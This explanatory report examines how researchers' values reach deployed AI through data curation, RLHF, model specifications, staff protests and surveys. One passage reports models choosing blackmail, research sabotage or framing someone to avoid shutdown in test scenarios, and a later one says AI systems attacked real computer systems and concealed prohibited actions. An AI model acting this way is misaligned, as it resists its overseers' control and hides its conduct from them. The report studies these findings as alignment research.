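# How Much Individual Researchers' Values Shape the Behavior of Deployed AI Systems

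## What would it mean for a researcher's values to shape a deployed system?

Large teams of researchers and engineers build AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They select the data a model learns from, write the rules it learns to follow, build filters around it and test it before customers get access. They also have views about what they should build and who should have it. Since 2018 some have acted on those views publicly, by signing petitions, refusing assignments or resigning. Others have objected in meetings that left no public record. It is hard to establish how much any of this changes the systems people use, because staff objections tend to coincide with bad press, customer complaints and legal risk.

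A person's values here are their convictions about what is right to build, sell or permit, as opposed to the instructions that come with the job. If an engineer trains a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions because company policy requires it, a colleague with other convictions would probably have done the same. The engineer's own values matter when the outcome would have been different without them. The counterfactual effect of staff is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they not acted. Staff can have such an effect through the many choices that managers leave to them, or through leverage, which is the ability to change an employer's decisions.

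### Who counts as rank-and-file technical staff

Rank-and-file technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build AI systems but hold no executive or board power. This excludes founders, even those who still write code. Founders can order staff to build their convictions into a product, so their influence needs no special explanation.

Scholars differ on which workers to include. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) include both "designers", who design, construct or apply AI technology, and "trainers", who feed data into it, fill its gaps with human labor or work under its direction, as Uber drivers do. They treat AI ethicists, who study systems for their potential to cause harm, as a separate group, but note that company-employed ethicists face much the same pressures as other employees. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective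 Action*, Reis (2025) uses "AI workers" only for researchers and engineers in company and academic labs. The term "rank-and-file technical staff" covers roughly Reis's group, but it excludes academics and includes in-house ethicists who do technical work.

### The path from research to deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In pre-training, a model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

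Values start to shape a system before training begins. Teams filter harmful material and dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that how developers curate this data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do.

Post-training follows a model's initial training, called pre-training, and teaches it how to behave with users. It needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labor. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalize those they don't. They alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, partly write down what they want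 in a model specification, a statement of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

Developers then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some of that software blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The system also includes a system prompt, standing instructions placed before a user's conversation that change a model's behavior without retraining it. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products, and one engineer can change a system's behavior in an afternoon if nobody checks the edit.

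Testing continues throughout this process and becomes formal as a release approaches. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments draw on model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, expert advice and experience with models already in use. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the system. A release gate is a review that a system must pass before the company uses it internally or offers it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model may therefore do real work inside a company while the public still considers it unreleased.

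Technical staff run the tests, but someone above them usually makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee under the company's nonprofit parent can require changes or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure.

After releasing a system, a developer must still decide who may use it and for what. Companies sell access to the public, to businesses that build products on the model, and to governments, on terms that differ by customer. A government contract may include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use the model for any legal purpose. Executives, lawyers and sales staff negotiate these terms, and the engineers who built the model may not be involved. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot recall them later.

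Technical staff have the most discretion early in the path to deployment, in data and post-training, and less towards the end. An engineer who dislikes how a model answers medical questions may be able to fix that as part of the job, but one who dislikes a defense contract has to persuade somebody else.

### What can change

Accounts of employee influence often conflate three distinct outcomes. Staff may change how a model behaves, such as what it refuses to do. They may change whether or when it ships. Or they may change who is allowed to use it and for what, as when a company drops a customer or writes a restriction into a contract. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can cancel a military contract without changing the model, or postpone a launch by a month and then ship the same product.

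A fourth kind of outcome is a change in a company's public policy, which need not alter any system. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles in June 2018 after months of staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to improve drone targeting. Such principles take effect only when someone retrains a model, stops a launch or turns down a sale because of them. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan similarly argue, in discussing ethics reviews, that written principles and procedures can improve accountability but do not solve the problem of a company overseeing itself unless the wider organization also changes.

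### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for how dissatisfied people respond in a 1970 book on declining firms, organizations and states. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A researcher who resigns has chosen exit, one who argues with a manager or signs a petition has chosen voice, and one who resigns with a public letter has chosen both. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave and, in Hirschman's scheme, more willing to speak up first.

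In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) revised the scheme in ways that fit AI companies rather well. Speaking up normally takes time and carries risk, so people leave it to others and hope to share in the result. But where the public interest is at stake, taking part can feel like a reward in itself, so people are more likely to speak up. Hirschman's example was American universities that owned shares in large corporations. Shareholders unhappy about ordinary business matters simply sold, but when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination, the universities tended to keep their shares and press management to change.

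Hirschman also argued that voice carries more information than exit. People who complain can explain in detail what is wrong, whereas management learns little from a silent departure. Management may not even notice the discontent if customers move among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, since each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Hirschman was writing about customers, but the same could happen with engineers who move between frontier labs. Each lab would lose some critics and hire others, and its staffing figures would look normal.

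Loyal employees may keep quiet where Hirschman expected loyal customers to speak up. Managers have authority over staff that a shop does not have over its customers, and they may take criticism for disloyalty. Leaving can also be hard, for example for an engineer whose shares have not yet vested or whose visa depends on the job.

### How a complaint moves through a company

Hirschman's terms describe the choices open to a person. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe the process that the complaint then goes through, in three steps.

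First, somebody notices a harm during ordinary work or an audit. Management then decides whether the company recognizes the harm and what rules apply to it. Managers may consult ethicists but keep control of the decision, and conflict is likely when acknowledging the harm would threaten a profitable product. Finally, if everyone agrees, trainers may relabel data or designers may alter the product. If they disagree, workers can accept the outcome, blow the whistle or organize.

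A complaint can fail at any of these steps. British Uber drivers who believed that an algorithm had wrongly dismissed them complained to the company, which did not accept that they had been harmed. In 2020 they went to the Dutch courts with more than a thousand individual cases going back two years. If Uber had agreed that the dismissals were wrong but offered a remedy that the drivers thought too small, the dispute would have been about the response, and the drivers would have needed different arguments.

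Workers also need a reason why the decision should be partly theirs, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find that they give three. The first is subjection, the claim that the system harms the workers themselves, as the Uber drivers maintained. The second is control over the product of their labor, the idea that people who make something are entitled to a say in its use. Microsoft employees made this argument in 2018 when they asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The third is close knowledge of the system. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for the "Star Wars" missile defense program would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They pointed out that bugs were inevitable and that anything so large was difficult to test.

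Designers rely mostly on control over their product. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 25 public collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020. They attribute eight wholly or mainly to designers, and seven of those rest on control alone. This is arguably the weakest of the three grounds inside a company, because the employer owns what its engineers make and can answer that its use is a business decision. Close knowledge is harder to dismiss, since it offers managers facts they may lack. But while it bears on whether a system will work safely, it does not settle whether an army or a police force should have a system that works well.

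### Five questions for any case

To credit staff with a change, one has to answer five questions:

1. What did the staff demand? A company may do something related that nobody asked for.
2. What changed: the model's behavior, its release, its permitted uses, or only the company's stated policy?
3. What other pressures were present? Customers, journalists, courts and competitors may have been enough on their own.
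4. Did the change last, or did the company reverse it once attention moved elsewhere?
5. Did another supplier do the work? If so, this is displacement, and the staff changed their employer's conduct without stopping the project.

An episode at Microsoft shows why the questions need separate answers. In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, about 250 employees emailed the company's leaders asking them to cancel its contract with the Seattle Police Department. Some had seen or suffered the police response to the protests. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that Microsoft ignored the demand but within weeks banned the use of its facial recognition software. The ban applied to one product, whereas the employees had asked the company to drop one customer. Microsoft also faced a national protest movement, and more than a year earlier researchers had publicly pressed Amazon to stop selling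 facial recognition to law enforcement. The email may have contributed to the ban, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it did. To say that the email reduced police use of facial recognition, one would also have to know how long the ban held and whether police forces bought the same capability elsewhere.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from disputes that became public. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built their archive by searching news databases for articles in which words such as "petition" or "strike" appeared near words such as "employee". Each case had to involve at least two workers and some attempt to take the issue beyond their own group. They searched only in English and acknowledge the resulting skew. Their full archive covers more than 300 actions across the technology industry, of which 72 percent took place in the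 United States, in Canada or online, and 58 percent at seven American corporations. Of the 25 actions that concerned AI, 19 involved an open letter. Open letters give reporters something to quote, so an archive built from news articles is more likely to include them than a conversation between an engineer and a team lead.

Published accounts therefore miss quiet successes, such as when a researcher persuades colleagues to drop a dataset or a manager shelves a feature because the team plainly hates it. They also miss quiet failures, such as an objection that a manager rejects in two minutes and the engineer never raises again. The missing successes make staff seem less influential than they are, the missing failures make them seem more influential, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

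The public cases are also unusual because workers turn to collective action mainly when other means are unavailable or have not worked. In most of the archived disputes, management had already shown some resistance, so the success rate of petitions is weak evidence of how often ordinary objections at work succeed.

Silence is hard to interpret, even for someone who can observe it. Brito Vieira (2020), in *The Great Wall of Silence*, a study of authoritarian regimes, argues that Hirschman's scheme should include silence alongside voice and exit. An engineer who says nothing may approve of the project, fear losing their job, or expect a colleague to speak up. Former employees may be silent because they signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize the company.

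Companies disclose little that would fill the gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know least about the systems that developers use only internally. Even formal decisions at the top of a company can go undisclosed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested the delay of a model, but this came out only in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

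## Whose values go into a model's training?

Technical staff have most of their discretion in training, and developers' published accounts of their methods show where one person's judgment can affect the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should abolish the death penalty. A model that has only been pre-trained might produce an essay for abolition, an angry forum post or a list of further questions, since its training data contains all of these. The finished product's answer depends on a series of choices that different people make in post-training.

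### From a person's judgment to a reward signal

Before a model is trained to answer questions about capital punishment, somebody writes guidelines on what a good answer looks like. The author might want the model to set out the main arguments on each side and offer no view, or to take a position if the user presses for one. Which is better can't be decided from the facts about capital punishment alone. The author also has to decide which parts of the question are factual, such as whether executions deter murder, and how firmly the model should state what research has found.

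The model then produces several answers to the same question, and human raters rank them by the guidelines. If the guidelines call for balance, a rater will pick an answer that gives arguments on both sides of the death penalty over one that only argues for abolition. But guidelines don't cover every case. When two answers both cover each side and one makes the case for executions more persuasively, a rater who opposes executions may find that answer slanted. Developers can also use another AI model to compare the answers according to written principles. This removes the rater's opinion from the comparison, but the judging model has leanings from its own training, which other people designed.

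Engineers next train a separate reward model to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a single number. In the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI, the gap between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. If the balanced answer about the death penalty scores 2 and the one-sided answer scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the balanced one is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' real choices by minimizing

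loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer the rater preferred, r_l is the score of the rejected answer, and σ converts log-odds into a probability.

The reward model learns which answer raters preferred but not why. It also doesn't preserve disagreement very well. If 60 percent of raters like one style of answer and 40 percent like another, the majority's style gets the higher score, and a model trained to get high scores may end up using that style nearly all the time.

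In the last step, the original model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained too hard on the score begins to exploit errors in the reward model. They also set the size of that penalty, choose the mix of questions and decide which trained version to keep. The death penalty may never come up in training, in which case the model's answer about it depends on how it generalizes from the questions that did.

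### The forty raters of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and were unusually frank about the people involved. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors wrote sample answers, ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and noted, among other things, whether an output expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but lacked this training.

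The researchers chose raters partly by how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. They also graded applicants' answers to delicate prompts. Nineteen raters later filled in a voluntary survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

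Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their raters' preferences and their own, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. The researchers' preferences mattered because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the training, because most of the prompts came from them. Many of those customers had come off a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

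Replacing individual members of InstructGPT's rater group would probably have changed little. The researchers hired a second group, without the screening test, who produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. In another test, the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 percent. However, only 7.7 percent of the prompts in the reward model's training data asked for opinionated content, and 1.1 percent for a moral judgment. The raters therefore agreed mostly on whether an answer was clear and did what the user wanted, and people who agree on that can still disagree about moral questions such as the death penalty.

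The researchers' own instructions mattered more, because this small team's choice of priorities affected what the model would do for every customer. During training they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Teaching the model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The resulting model followed most instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

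### Who writes the specifications now

In 2022, guidance like this was in instructions for contractors. Frontier labs now publish much of it in their model specifications, so outsiders can see some of the authors' names.

A few people wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude in more than 20,000 words, by the count of the legal publication Lawfare. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote the majority. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty, absolute prohibitions and concentrations of power, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Jared Kaplan helped set the direction, and Holden Karnofsky commented throughout. Olah and Kaplan are co-founders of Anthropic,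 but the two lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, are researchers rather than executives.

The acknowledgements list 43 staff members and 17 outside commenters, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill and a Catholic bishop. Several Claude models also commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is listed among the people who gave feedback, but no one is listed as having approved the final version.

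Carlsmith had been at Anthropic for only about two months when it published the constitution in January 2026. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had worked since 2019 at a grantmaking organization, where he investigated the risks of powerful AI, and was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The constitution's provisions on concentrations of power apply to Anthropic too, so Claude should refuse to help the company seize power illegitimately. A different author might have left this out, but Anthropic's managers chose one who had spent years working on such risks, and they published a text that limits what their own model will do for them. It is hard to say how much of that provision to credit to Carlsmith and how much to the people who hired him.

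OpenAI spreads authorship more widely. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other functions give input, and a broad group from several functions approves the final updates. A researcher can therefore get a strongly held view into the Spec, but only in a form that colleagues with different responsibilities will accept. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which presumably gives lawyers and policy staff firm grounds for objecting.

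The rules can also conflict with the convictions of people who train the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan without first questioning the ethics of selling tobacco. An engineer who thinks the industry is indefensible would still have to train the model to help. Most rules about tone and viewpoint are defaults, which users and business customers can override within safety limits. For example, a debate coach could get a one-sided speech against the death penalty, whatever the people who wrote the Spec think of the subject.

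Both companies take outside advice, but neither has to follow it. OpenAI collects comments on the Spec through feedback forms and public criticism. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though some early findings led to changes. At Anthropic, even the primary author, Askell, has no guaranteed say in later versions, and her influence on the text lasts only as long as the company gives her the job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks Anthropic to promise to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them.

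### How far written values take hold

A specification affects users only as far as training makes the model follow it, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its own. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it cannot cover every situation that comes up in use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

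*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of closing this gap at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and can blackmail him with this. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

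Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 percent to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. To get this reasoning, they gave a short instruction to the model writing the examples, then deleted the instruction before training. The most effective version described an agent that opposed deception and argued loudly against unjust rules, but left the final decision to humans. Somebody at Anthropic had to have a definite view of how an AI should disagree with the people in charge of it, and a few sentences expressing that view produced most of the reduction.

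Another dataset, made up of conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked at least as well with much less text. Three million tokens (fragments of words) brought the rate down to about 1 percent, while examples resembling the test had taken about 85 million tokens to do the same. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 percent. The constitution's wording seems to have affected the model's behavior in situations quite unlike the training conversations.

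In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, they found that further reinforcement learning did not wipe out the benefit of such documents.

They also found signs of shallow learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as if they had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it.

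*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had prohibited.

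Lindsey was giving an overall judgment rather than reporting an experiment, and Kutasov and colleagues took measurements in only a handful of invented scenarios. Their methods had also been in use for every Claude production model since Opus 4.5, and this kind of training did not prevent the later incidents. Written values probably hold best where developers can anticipate the situation and check the results. People often ask chatbots about the death penalty, so a company can tell whether its rule is working. An author's ideas are less certain to shape how an AI agent behaves when it works unsupervised on a computer network.

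### Do models share their makers' politics?

Researchers outside the labs cannot observe how the rules are written, but they can test whether finished models share the leanings of the people who built them. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models from several countries to describe a long list of political figures, then had each model rate how favorable its own descriptions were. Western and Chinese models differed in whom they presented favorably. The same model also gave different assessments in English and in Chinese, and Western models differed among themselves.

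*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. Models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated Americans than models trained without it did. This fits what is known of the InstructGPT raters' education, but few of the raters surveyed were American, so the shift is unlikely to be a simple copy of their own politics.

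These studies can show that models have leanings that vary with the company, country and language, but they cannot trace those leanings to any person. A difference between a Chinese and an American model might come from the training text, the raters, the specification or the law. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, which leaves engineers there little choice on some subjects. Differences between one model's answers in two languages point towards training data, because the same staff built the model. Differences among Western labs' models are better evidence that company decisions matter, because those labs train on much of the same text. However, executives could as easily have made those decisions as researchers.

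To isolate one person's effect, a lab would have to train the same base model several times, each time with guidelines written by a different employee, and compare the results. Ouyang and colleagues called for roughly this kind of research in 2022, noting that nobody knew exactly how different instructions to raters would change a model.

### Two edits to Grok

The most direct case of one person altering a deployed model involved its system prompt rather than its training. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI. He said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed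 it out.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI announced that somebody had bypassed its normal review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt early on May 14, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. These replies stopped within about a day.

Both explanations come only from xAI, which has an obvious interest in blaming an individual. The company never publicly named the person behind the May edit. Musk, who owns xAI, had himself repeatedly claimed that white South Africans faced persecution, so it is unsafe to assume that an ordinary employee made that edit out of private conviction. The February edit protected Musk from criticism, and the employee may have been guessing at what he would want. Still, if xAI's account is right, each edit shows that one person with access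 could change what millions of users read without going through raters or a reward model.

The edits didn't last because they were easy to notice and easy to undo. Users could get Grok to print its prompt, and anyone on X could read its replies. Deleting a line from a prompt takes minutes, whereas a fault that arises in training, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, may force a company to withdraw a whole version of the model. Nobody at xAI had reason to defend the edits either, because Musk had promoted Grok as a chatbot that would seek the truth, and the edits undermined that claim.

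After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. It commits in its Model Spec never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This covers instructions from executives as well as edits by a lone engineer.

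Only the few people whose job is to shape a model's values have lasting influence over them. They write the specification, design the training data and decide what raters should reward. But managers choose these people and can reassign them. Other departments can block their wording, customers can override many of their defaults, and the model may not learn what they meant to teach. Each of them probably makes less difference than their byline suggests, because a company that wants a certain kind of author would look for a similar one if the first declined. The thousands of other engineers and researchers at these companies can only propose changes, which someone else must accept.

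## What do AI staff object to, and what happens when they say so at work?

Engineers and researchers who propose a change have a better chance when colleagues share their convictions, and on many questions colleagues don't.

### What researchers value, and where they split

The broadest evidence comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the team believes is the largest of its kind. In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 replies, about 4.3 percent of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. Only 23 percent of respondents worked in industry or government, so the results represent the profession that frontier labs recruit from better than they represent the labs' own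 staff.

People who answer such surveys may also differ from those who don't. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to an earlier survey of AI researchers. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people and those keen to be heard are more likely to reply.

According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent of the UCL respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. Their answers varied widely when they were asked for their single biggest worry. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe humanity cannot recover from. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an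 earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, lists "Researchers do not speak with one voice" as its first finding.

One of the sharper divisions was over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or beats humans at most tasks, is inevitable. About half of respondents thought so and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought so were more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent). Those who disagreed worried more about hype. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, and researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much.

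Respondents agreed more about training data. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. In industry, 43 percent wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators first, about the same share as in universities. AI companies have nevertheless trained their models largely on material whose creators they never asked, so an opinion can be common among researchers without becoming company practice.

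Military work divides researchers too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for its 2020 report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Most respondents were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian, though the survey predates the current generation of models. In the UCL survey, researchers were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education, but someone with that preference might still accept defense work. A petition against a military contract therefore may not reflect the views of colleagues who did not sign it.

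In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic compares its employees' expectations about AI with those of other Americans (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The survey polled 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Ninety-one percent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

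These forecasts are not moral views, but they affect what people think is worth objecting to. An engineer who expects systems of that power within four years has more reason than one who expects modest improvements to worry about a flaw in how a model treats its instructions.

Employers also influence their staff's values through hiring. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. Its staff still differ widely. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguished true believers, people hoping to gain from the stock market listing, and effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do the most good.

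### What engineers raise, and what they get

The fullest study of everyday objections predates the spread of chatbots and deals with software in general. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited through Twitter, programming message boards, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. Because people with concerns chose to take part, the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

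Respondents raised military uses most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Those with military concerns mainly feared their work would injure or kill people, and five of them had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Others had more mundane complaints, such as a product that collected customers' locations without needing them, or a shop that told customers an item was almost sold out when it wasn't.

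Widder and colleagues sorted these concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question. The narrowest were about bugs. One engineer reported a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several serious crane accidents had recently made the news, so everybody was already anxious about the simulations. The company investigated at once and found a data entry error.

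The same engineer could not get a problem fixed when it was an intended feature. A client wanted software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance, which could have wrongly denied people flood cover. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood, suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check. The client did not care. The engineer's manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit. Skill at persuasion is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same person raised both problems and neither fix was very large. The crane company wanted correct simulations, but the insurance client saw no benefit in adding a "maybe".

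A manager's agreement did not always lead to a change. Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees' whereabouts on their personal phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the proposal as too much work.

Occasionally an engineer managed to redirect a project. One machine learning researcher was uneasy about software that would identify people from their faces, which police or border guards could use for surveillance. The researcher got the team to build facial verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The researcher raised the ethical problem but argued mainly that the team was understaffed and verification was easier to build. It is hard to say how much the researcher's values contributed, because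 an understaffed team might have chosen the easier project anyway.

The broadest objections were to the organization's purpose. An engineer who prevented fraud at a payday lender did not object to that task but thought the lending itself was wrong. Raising this seemed pointless because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company. Some people in this position looked for other work, and some asked for a different assignment. One respondent's employer allowed anyone to decline work on software for military use. Such a rule lets engineers avoid work that violates their conscience, but the company can still assign that work to a colleague.

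Engineers could sometimes win by risking their jobs. One refused to take part in the rushed rollout of a hospital software update that might have endangered patients, and told the manager to write up a reprimand or a dismissal. Management then reconsidered whether the update was needed. Few people can take that risk, and Widder and colleagues heard repeatedly about dependents, medical conditions and a lack of savings. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a worker's right to stay in the United States to a job, had to find new work quickly or leave the country if they lost their jobs. Several respondents described hostile managers, but others found it harder to object when the boss was friendly. A remote worker said that feeling less connected to the manager had made objecting easier.

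### Specialists and product managers

Large technology companies have also hired people whose job is to raise such concerns, and two studies describe the difficulties they faced. For *Where responsible AI meets reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners in industry and found that an organization's structure and culture often hindered their work, for example because nobody was clearly accountable or because the work did not count towards performance targets. For *Walking the walk of AI ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when colleagues were preparing a launch. Their contribution was hard to measure in companies run on metrics, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a personal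 risk each time they raised a problem.

The specialists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers, who decide what a team builds next and prepare it for release. Engineers in Widder and colleagues' study likewise saw product managers as people they had to convince. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they saw their role in the use of generative AI. They interviewed 25 in the United States, most of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mainly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Google funded the research. A large technology company circulated the call for interviewees, so people with an interest in responsible AI may be overrepresented.

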